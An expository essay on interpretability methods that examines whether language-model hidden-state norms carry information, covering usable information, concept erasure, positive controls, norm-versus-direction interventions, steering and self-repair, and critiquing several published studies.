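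The random splits give little support to either reading. On those splits, deleting the first half of BERT's dimensions raised the score by only 0.005. For GloVe, a gain of 0.025 on the fixed split became a loss of 0.016 on the random splits, and the two halves scored the same. The large gains on the fixed split therefore depend heavily on the choice of its seven test expressions. The 99% interval of ±0.0002 around BERT's score does not account for that choice.

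Deleting half of a vector can't add information, so if a probe does better on the remaining half, the probe trained on the whole vector must have failed to use information available to it. Halving the inputs probably made learning easier, since it nearly halved the number of weights the probe had to fit to 814 sentences. The second premise can thus fail even when a probe scores well above chance.

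### Information that a probe can't use

Encryption is the standard example of information that is present but unusable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) describes encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because mutual information allows for unlimited computation, including enough to break the code. A reader who can't break it learns nothing about the plans.

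The theory therefore measures information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest any can achieve when it sees X. If the family contains every possible function, their difference is ordinary mutual information. In the earlier example of four points that no weighted sum can separate into plural and singular, the vectors contain 1 bit of usable information for a small neural network and 0 bits for a linear probe.

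Processing a vector can't increase its mutual information with a label, but it can increase the usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the same reasoning to neural networks, whose learned representations can hold more usable information than the text they come from.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained probes to distinguish the hidden states of toxic and non-toxic prompts in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with 86.8% accuracy. They then applied MiMiC, a method that shifts and stretches hidden states so that the two groups have the same mean and covariance. New probes on the transformed states scored only 71.3%. But when they applied the inverse of MiMiC's map, new probes scored 84.9%. Inverting a fixed map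 can't add information about the label, so the transformed states must have contained the information these last probes used.

Usable information depends on the best predictor in a family, which training may not find. A network with 100 hidden units can add up BERT's random coordinates, so by this definition much of the norm's information about bigram shift remains usable after dimension ablation. The probe would then score low because training failed. A researcher who sees only a chance score cannot tell this apart from a probe that is too simple or information that is absent.

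### Linear erasure and nonlinear probes

Some concept erasure methods guarantee that one kind of probe will fail while leaving most of the information in place. These methods are meant to remove a property, such as gender, from a set of vectors and keep everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), published in 2023, is a linear method that changes the vectors so that every class has the same mean.

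If two classes have the same mean vector μ, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected log loss than one that ignores the vector. A linear probe gives each vector x a score w·x + b, so both classes have the same average score, w·μ + b. Because log loss is a convex function of the score, the average loss over each class is at least as large as the loss at that average score. Replacing every score with w·μ + b therefore never increases the expected loss.

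A nonlinear probe can still use any other difference between the classes, including a difference in norm. Suppose singular sentences have the vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and plural ones have (6, 8) and (−6, −8), all equally common. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove, and every linear probe fails as measured by log loss. But the norm is 5 for every singular sentence and 10 for every plural one.

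Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured how much nonlinear probes can recover from real vectors after LEACE. Their results, as the probes' accuracy, were:

| Vectors | Property | Chance | Original vectors | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors of words | Whether the word is male-biased or female-biased | 50% | 100% | 96.3% |
| BERT vectors of short biographies | Gender of the person | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
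| Vectors of tweets from a sentiment model | African-American or Standard American English | 50% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

These results are consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers only linear probes. But anyone who checked the biographies with only a linear probe would have concluded that the gender information was gone, even though a small neural network could still identify gender almost every time.

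Saillenfest and Lemberger's method makes the whole distributions of the classes similar, as well as their means. In one setting, it reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from the biographies to 55.9%. However, it kept only 150 of the 768 dimensions, and the accuracy for profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

Some earlier methods tried to defeat nonlinear probes by computing many nonlinear features of each vector and then applying linear erasure to them. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this blocks only linear probes on those features, so a probe that combines the features nonlinearly may still succeed.

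Complete absence of information, or statistical independence, is a much stronger condition, which requires that no function of the vector correlate with any function of the label. A finite dataset can't establish this without further assumptions. A function with a sharp peak at each training vector can reproduce any set of labels, so it would correlate with the labels even if they were independent of the vectors. Akbari and colleagues therefore consider only smooth functions and assume that any real dependence has a smooth structure. Good encryption violates this assumption, because two nearly identical messages can have completely different encrypted forms.

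The same limit applies to other attempts to recover erased information. In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) try to make video generators produce concepts that developers had erased. They say that failing to recover a concept does not prove that it was completely removed.

### Testing for absence

To find out whether the norm holds any information, the best first step is to drop the random coordinates and train a probe on the norm alone. Klubička and Kelleher kept the number of dimensions fixed so that they could compare scores across conditions, but this test only compares the probe's score with chance, which doesn't require equal numbers of inputs.

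Because the norm is a single number, it is also easy to examine thoroughly. A researcher can sort the sentences by norm, divide them into ten equal groups and calculate the share of plurals in each. This would reveal relationships that a linear probe misses, such as plurals being common among both very short and very long vectors. With 10,000 sentences, each share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the share hardly varies, the norm alone probably contains little information about the property, though it could still matter in combination with the direction.

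No such check exists for a direction with hundreds of coordinates, so researchers need several families of probes. Simai and colleagues used three kinds on BERT vectors of tweets after erasing dialect information from the vectors. On one dataset, a neural network predicted the dialect with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%. Always choosing the more common dialect gave 50.1%. On a second dataset, where that baseline was 63.1%, the network scored highest (64.1%) and the nearest-neighbour classifier lowest (62.4%). A researcher who had used only the network would have underestimated how much dialect information remained in the first dataset.

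They used a network with five hidden layers for their main results. They warn that the standard library's network, which has a single hidden layer of 100 units and was common in earlier erasure research, underestimates the remaining information. Klubička and Kelleher used that 100-unit network.

The amount of data matters as much as the probe. Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the erased vectors were independent of dialect, using a permutation test on 20 separate samples. On the first dataset, the test detected dependence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of the 20 with 2,000 tweets, and 13 of the 20 with 5,000. If the erasure were perfect, the test would give a false alarm in about 1 sample in 20. If they had stopped at 1,000 tweets, they might have concluded that no information about dialect was left.

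#### A planted signal

A positive control tests the second premise directly. The researcher plants a signal of known strength, runs the same procedure, and sees whether the probe finds it. For the idiom study, the steps could be as follows, assuming that BERT's norms average 9 with a standard deviation of 0.6:

1. Shuffle the 1,205 norms among the sentences, which breaks any real link between norm and label.
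2. Subtract 0.21 from the norm of every idiomatic sentence. The average norm is then 9.00 for literal sentences and 8.79 for idiomatic ones, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, so a norm-only probe should score about 0.60.
3. Replace each vector's coordinates with random ones, scaled to its new norm. Train the original kind of probe on the 814 training sentences and score it on the 391 test sentences, 50 times.
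4. Repeat the whole procedure with new shuffles, because a single shuffle can make the planted signal unusually easy or hard to find in the test set.

This signal is only as strong as the correlation implies, but it holds equally for every expression, so it should transfer to new ones. A rough calculation suggests that even a simple linear probe, which weights each coordinate by the difference between its class averages, would score about 0.55. The neural probe might do worse because it can memorise noise.

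If the neural probe averaged 0.53 with the planted signal, it could detect a transferable signal of that size, and its actual score of 0.499 would be evidence that BERT's norm doesn't contain one. Differences between expressions would then be the better explanation of the correlation. If the probe averaged 0.50, the procedure couldn't detect such signals, and the published score wouldn't be evidence for or against them. Planting weaker and stronger signals would show the smallest one the procedure can detect.

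The control's usefulness depends on how closely the planted signal resembles a real one. A probe that finds a simple difference in average length might still miss a more complicated pattern.

#### Bounding the effect

A score that does not differ significantly from chance may still be compatible with a sizeable effect. An equivalence test requires evidence that any effect is negligible. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as an AUC of 0.52. The researcher concludes that any effect is too small to matter only if the upper confidence limit falls below this value.

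If a norm-only probe scored exactly 0.50 on the idiom study's 391 test sentences, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be about 0.55. That would count against the 0.60 that the correlation implies, but it could not rule out a weaker signal. The true limit would be higher than 0.55 because sentences with the same expression are not independent. Getting the limit below 0.52 would take about 2,300 independent test sentences, half in each class. More sentences with the same seven expressions would help only a little, so a stricter test would need more expressions.

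An equivalence test puts a limit on the probe's score, so it can't make up for a weak probe. With enough test sentences, a probe that can't detect information in the norm will easily pass. The probe has to be tested on the planted signal first, to show that it would have exceeded the limit if the information had been there.

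## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Every probe described so far read vectors extracted from the network. To find out whether the network uses a norm or a direction, a researcher has to change the vector while the model is running and measure the effect on the output. Interpreting the results requires care because most current language models divide out a hidden state's norm at the start of every layer, though the norm still affects the output indirectly.

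### What scaling a hidden state does

In most current language models, each layer works on a normalised copy of the hidden state and adds its output to the original, which keeps its length. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out the common version, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = G·h/σ(h), where σ(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

Here G multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The divisor σ(h) is the norm of h divided by √d, so doubling h doubles the divisor too and leaves the result unchanged. LayerNorm, the older version that GPT-2 and Pythia use, first subtracts the average coordinate, but a positive factor cancels in the same way. (Both versions add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only for very short vectors.)

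Let g(h) be what the next layer adds to the hidden state. Because the layer receives the same normalised input whatever the length of h, g(αh) = g(h) for any positive α. If a researcher multiplies the hidden state by α, the state after the next layer is therefore

αh + g(h) = α·(h + g(h)/α)

The next normalisation removes the overall factor of α, so scaling the hidden state by α has the same effect as leaving it unscaled and dividing the layer's contribution by α.

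Suppose h is (3, 4) and the next layer adds (4, −3). The sum is (7, 1), with direction (0.99, 0.14). If the researcher first doubles h to (6, 8), the sum is (10, 5), with direction (0.89, 0.45). Halving the layer's contribution instead of doubling h gives (3, 4) + (2, −1.5) = (5, 2.5), which has the same direction as (10, 5).

The same holds over several layers. Scaling by α divides all later contributions by α relative to everything that came before, and the later contributions may also change because their inputs now have a different direction. Adding the same vector turns a longer hidden state less. For example, a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns a state of norm 20 by 14 degrees and one of norm 40 by 7 degrees. No layers add anything after the last one, so scaling the final hidden state doesn't affect the prediction. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small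 Language Models*, makes a similar point about adding a vector just before the final normalisation, where the vector's size matters only relative to the size of the state already there.

A probe can therefore read a property from the norm of a hidden state, while the next layer can read that property only if the direction also encodes it. In BERT, by contrast, normalisation is the last operation in each layer, so the next layer receives the norm intact and could use any information it holds.

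### Two changes of the same size

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared changes in norm with changes in direction in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer LayerNorm model. A large rotation will do more damage than a slight change in length, so they made both changes move the hidden state by the same distance δ.

To change the norm, they multiply h by

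α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

and choose the sign at random. To change the direction, they pick a random unit vector v perpendicular to h and rotate h towards it:

h′ = ‖h‖·(cos θ·h/‖h‖ + sin θ·v), where θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

Rotating a vector of length ‖h‖ by θ moves its tip by ‖h‖·√(2(1 − cos θ)), and setting this distance equal to δ gives the angle. For a hidden state of norm 20, δ = 5 either changes the norm to 25 or 15 or turns the direction by 14.4 degrees. With δ = 1, the norm changes to 21 or 19, or the direction turns by 2.9 degrees.

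They changed every token's hidden state in each of layers 8 to 15 and measured the model's loss and its accuracy on subject-verb agreement. The loss was the average negative log probability of the correct next token on 281 Wikipedia sentences, and it was 4.107 in the intact model. They tested agreement with 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", counting the model as right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The intact model was right on 89.5% of pairs.

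| Distance δ | Loss increase, norm changed | Loss increase, direction changed | Agreement, norm changed | Agreement, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At δ = 1, changing the direction raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing the norm. But changing the norm had the larger effect on agreement, reducing it by 20.4 percentage points at δ = 5, compared with 1.6 for changing the direction.

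Normalisation explains at least part of the gap in loss. The change of norm and the rotation move the hidden states by the same distance, but the next layer receives a normalised copy, which keeps only the rotation. A small change of norm can therefore increase the loss only by reweighting contributions, and at δ = 1 it reweights them by about 5% per layer. Given this architecture, one would expect a large gap at small distances whether or not the norm held any information.

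The changes in direction and norm also stop moving the hidden states by equal distances after the first perturbed layer. By layer 15, the hidden states had moved 35.9 from their original positions when the direction changed and 12.7 when the norm changed. By the final layer, these distances were 123.8 and 38.9. Vardhan and Teja report that changes in direction grow 24.8-fold from the initial 5, but this includes the seven further perturbations. Eight independent steps of length 5 would add up to about 14 without amplification. By layer 15, the layers had therefore amplified the changes in direction, while the changes in norm had only accumulated.

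Repetition also makes δ = 5 a substantial change in norm. Vardhan and Teja put typical norms at 15 to 25, and the sum of eight random steps of ±5 has a standard deviation of 14. If the signs are independent and we ignore what the layers add between steps, about 18% of tokens that start at norm 20 would reach zero at some point. A hidden state close to zero has lost nearly everything the earlier layers put there. With a larger δ, a single step can reach or pass zero. The formula for α requires δ to be smaller than the norm, but δ went up to 20. With a norm of 15 and δ = 20, a downward step gives α = −1/3, which reverses the vector's direction.

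### Testing the claim of a double dissociation

Vardhan and Teja call their result a double dissociation. In neuroscience, this means that damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) calls double dissociation neuroscience's gold standard for showing that a system has separate modules. Vardhan and Teja infer only that direction and norm have "partially distinct computational roles".

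Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap at δ = 5. The experiment used only five random seeds, which vary the noise but not the sentences. But with 200 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is two to three percentage points.

Repeated rescaling seems to be especially bad for agreement in this model, and unequal overall damage does not explain the gap either. Changing the direction at δ = 5 raised the loss by 3.757 and left agreement at 87.9%. Changing the norm at δ = 10 raised the loss by slightly less, 3.262, but agreement fell to 56.0%, close to chance.

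Differences between the two measures could produce a crossover even without separate roles, though. Loss depends on the probability of every correct token, while agreement depends only on which of two nearly identical sentences is more probable. With the direction changed at δ = 10, the loss was about 11.2, which is worse than the 10.8 from giving all 50,304 tokens the same probability. The model still chose the right sentence 77% of the time.

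Suppose, for example, that the grammatical sentence has a log probability of −40 and the ungrammatical one −42. If a rotation lowers both by 30, the loss rises enormously, but the model still prefers the grammatical sentence. If rescaling lowers the first by 5 and the second by 2, the loss rises much less, but the model now prefers the ungrammatical one. The preference reverses because rescaling lowers the grammatical sentence's log probability by 3 more than the other's, which outweighs its original lead of 2. Neither result requires damage to a part of the model that specialises in syntax.

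An older objection to inferring modules from such patterns comes from *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014), which argues that a single process can in principle explain any pure double dissociation between two brain regions. The regions need only respond to the same underlying demand, with neither response simply rising or falling as demand increases. For example, one region might be most active at moderate demand and the other at high demand. The paper adds that including a third factor could in theory rule out such explanations. Vardhan and Teja's design has no such factor, and their case is further from the original logic because norm and direction aren't two regions. Damaging the norm in one layer alters the direction in the next, because that is how a change of norm takes effect.

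Their explanation for the effect on agreement is that the norm encodes a word's depth in the grammatical tree. In the intact model the two correlate at 0.142, so depth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in norm. Changing the norms lowered the correlation to 0.036, but random rescaling would weaken any such correlation, whether or not the model used it. Reweighting is at least as plausible a cause. Random rescaling gives each token a different balance of contributions from earlier and later layers. If a subject noun's hidden state shrank, what later layers added might outweigh the information about whether the noun is singular or plural. Multiplying all tokens' hidden states by the same factor would help separate the two explanations, because it would change this balance while keeping the norms in proportion.

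#### The repair experiments

Vardhan and Teja also tried to trace how the damage spreads. They ran the intact model, saved its attention outputs, and inserted them into a run with perturbed hidden states. If attention transmits the damage, restoring its outputs should undo some of it. They then did the same with the outputs of LayerNorm in layers 8 to 15.

| Repair (δ = 5) | Loss damage undone, direction changed | Loss damage undone, norm changed |
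|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs restored | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| LayerNorm outputs restored | 13.7% | 29.9% |

They conclude that changes in direction act largely through attention and changes in norm partly through LayerNorm. They acknowledge that about 70% of the damage remained in either case.

However, the two repairs don't isolate separate pathways, because LayerNorm's outputs are the inputs to a layer's attention mechanism and feed-forward network. Clean inputs produce clean outputs, so restoring LayerNorm in layers 8 to 15 also restores attention there. It should therefore undo at least as much damage as restoring attention in the same layers, unless the repairs interfere with each other. For changes in direction, it undid half as much. Two parallel pathways can't explain these numbers. The cause may be a mismatch between the clean outputs and the perturbed hidden states they are added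 to.

The attention result also did not hold in OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model. Restoring attention undid more of the damage from changing the norm (34.4%) than from changing the direction (27.0%), although changing the direction still raised the loss far more (32.7 times as much at δ = 2).

#### Models with RMSNorm

In TinyLlama-1.1B, the only RMSNorm model in the study, even the result for loss was reversed. At δ = 2, changing the norm did about five times as much damage as changing the direction. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation is responsible.

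The derivation above gives no reason to expect this, since RMSNorm cancels a change of scale just as LayerNorm does. The size of the hidden states might explain it better. A step of 2 is a tenth of the length of a hidden state with norm 20 but twice the length of one with norm 1, so a downward step would reverse the shorter vector's direction. Setting δ to a fixed fraction of each model's typical norm would test this explanation.

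Results from other RMSNorm models also suggest that the normalisation type is not the explanation. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models' main task was to complete sentences such as "Four months from January is". For each possible answer, Haim and McNamee averaged the directions of the last token's hidden state over the prompts that led to it. They then replaced the last token's direction with the average for a different month, keeping its norm. In roughly the last third of the layers, this shifted the models' predictions towards the new month. Giving the token the typical norm for the other month had no effect in any layer, apart from small fluctuations.

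Part of this null result was predictable, because changing a norm reweights contributions but adds nothing that points towards May in particular. The change may also have been tiny, because the last token is the same word in every prompt and its typical norm may hardly vary with the answer. Haim and McNamee didn't match the distances of their two interventions, whereas Vardhan and Teja did.

They suggest that the norm of the final hidden state works like a temperature setting, making the predictions sharper or flatter. But all three models normalise that state before applying the output matrix, so its norm can't have this effect.

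### Norms under steering

Aparin and Gaintseva's probes found little information about truthfulness, toxicity or sentiment in the norm. The two researchers also asked whether the norm matters in steering, which means pushing a model's hidden states towards a concept to change what it writes.

For each concept they took the average hidden state of positive examples, subtracted that of negative examples, and scaled the difference to a unit vector s. At a layer three quarters of the way through the model, they replaced every token's hidden state, of norm r, with

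y = β·r·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v)

Here v is the token's original direction with its component along s removed, rescaled to length 1. The number γ is the cosine between the new state and the concept, so it sets the steering strength, and β is the ratio of the new norm to the old one. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of its value without steering, averaged over seven models and four datasets.

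| Steering strength γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

The headline result is that a 20% longer hidden state reduces perplexity by a factor of 1.8, from 151.8 to 83.5 in the bottom row. That result comes from steering at 0.7, and a model whose perplexity has risen 83-fold is still useless. Steering at 0.7 also changed the models' behaviour less than steering at 0.5 did, so nobody would choose it. At 0.5 the longer hidden state reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.3, and at 0.1 it did not reduce it. The norm had little influence on the steering itself, as the score for the intended behaviour varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four values of β at each strength.

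Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that the norm limits how much a hidden state can represent. Strong steering would then crowd out other information, and a longer vector would make room for it. But the next layer receives the same normalised input whatever β is, so a longer vector gives that layer no more room. In these models, β can work only by changing the weight of what later layers add, which is 17% lower at β = 1.2.

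The derivation suggests why this could help. At γ = 0.7, steering shrinks the part of the hidden state unrelated to the concept to √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 71% of r. Later layers then add contributions of roughly the usual size to a much smaller original. Lengthening the state by 20% brings the unrelated part back to 86% of r. Steering by simple addition leaves this part unchanged. If the original state has no component along s, adding enough of s to reach a cosine of 0.7 makes the vector 40% longer. Aparin and Gaintseva found that this method kept perplexity much lower under strong steering than rotation at constant norm. They did not test β above 1.2, so a larger value might have done better.

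Their experiment used one layer per model, one random seed and two splits of the data. The ordering was still very regular, and β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons at the highest strength.

### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, the norm adds almost nothing to what probes can read from the direction. Vardhan and Teja also trained probes for parts of speech on Pythia's hidden states. These scored 82.3% on the full states, 81.6% on the direction alone and 29.7% on the norm alone, where chance was 16.7%, so Pythia's norm does hold some information.

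In both studies, a modest change of norm also did little harm to an otherwise healthy model. At γ = 0.1, Aparin and Gaintseva's models had nearly the same perplexity at 90% and at 120% of the original norm. Vardhan and Teja's smallest change raised the loss by only 0.009.

At δ = 5, by contrast, changing Pythia's norms by 20–33% doubled its perplexity, while Aparin and Gaintseva found no comparable effect from a 20% change. The experiments differ enough to explain this. Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied all tokens by the same factor, once, in a late layer with few contributions still to come. Vardhan and Teja raised or lowered each hidden state's norm at random, eight times, in the middle of the network. All seven of Aparin and Gaintseva's models use RMSNorm and remained stable, which also makes TinyLlama look like an exception.

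The studies can't be compared on syntax, because Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test it. Llama or Qwen could also lose subject-verb agreement under random rescaling. Running both kinds of rescaling on the same models, and measuring loss and agreement, would settle most of the open questions.

### When an intervention changes nothing

An ablation in a running network that hardly changes the output is as ambiguous as a failed probe. The network may not have used what the researcher removed, or later components may have made up for the loss, which interpretability researchers call self-repair.

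McGrath and colleagues measured the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for the removal of an earlier one, in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Each layer's output contributes directly to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next word. Without compensation, removing a layer should lower the correct word's logit by at least that layer's direct contribution. For 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. In the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

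Some self-repair comes from normalisation alone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. If no later component responds, the change in the correct word's logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

where S and S′ are the final normalisation's divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. Removing a head usually shortens the final hidden state, so S′ is smaller than S and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose that the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.31, because rescaling adds 0.2 to the rest and takes 0.01 from the head's share. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they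 warn against treating the figure as precise. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

Other self-repair comes from components that normally weaken the model's prediction. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy "Mary" to the output, while two later heads reduce the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When researchers remove the copying heads, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the two later heads suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to those two heads.

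In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general comes from later components that were already opposing a signal and oppose it less as it shrinks, rather than from components that switch on in response to damage. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the responses at levels in between fairly well.

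Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different quantities. Also, removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, while swapping a signal for its opposite may not.

Self-repair also depends on the model's size, as Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. On the Mary-and-John task, they removed enough copying heads to reduce the difference between the two names' scores by 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the model favoured the right name slightly more than before. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits were not restored. The smaller model's suppressing heads normally hold back 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so it has much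 more suppression to release.

Pythia-410M is also the model Vardhan and Teja used for most of their work. Gupta and colleagues' result covers one task and one set of heads, but it shows that this model can compensate for the loss of a component it clearly uses. A small effect from changing the norm in Pythia-410M could therefore mean that the model doesn't use the norm, that the reweighting was slight, or that later components offset the change.

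Researchers can help tell these apart by recording every later component's direct contribution before and after the intervention. If the contributions stay the same, no later component has compensated. If they change, the researchers can hold them at their original values and see how large the effect would have been without those changes.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing the normalisation during an ablation, which makes sense when ablating an attention head but not when ablating a norm. If the divisor in the final normalisation is frozen, doubling the last hidden state doubles its contribution to every logit, although the same change has no effect on the logits in the intact model.
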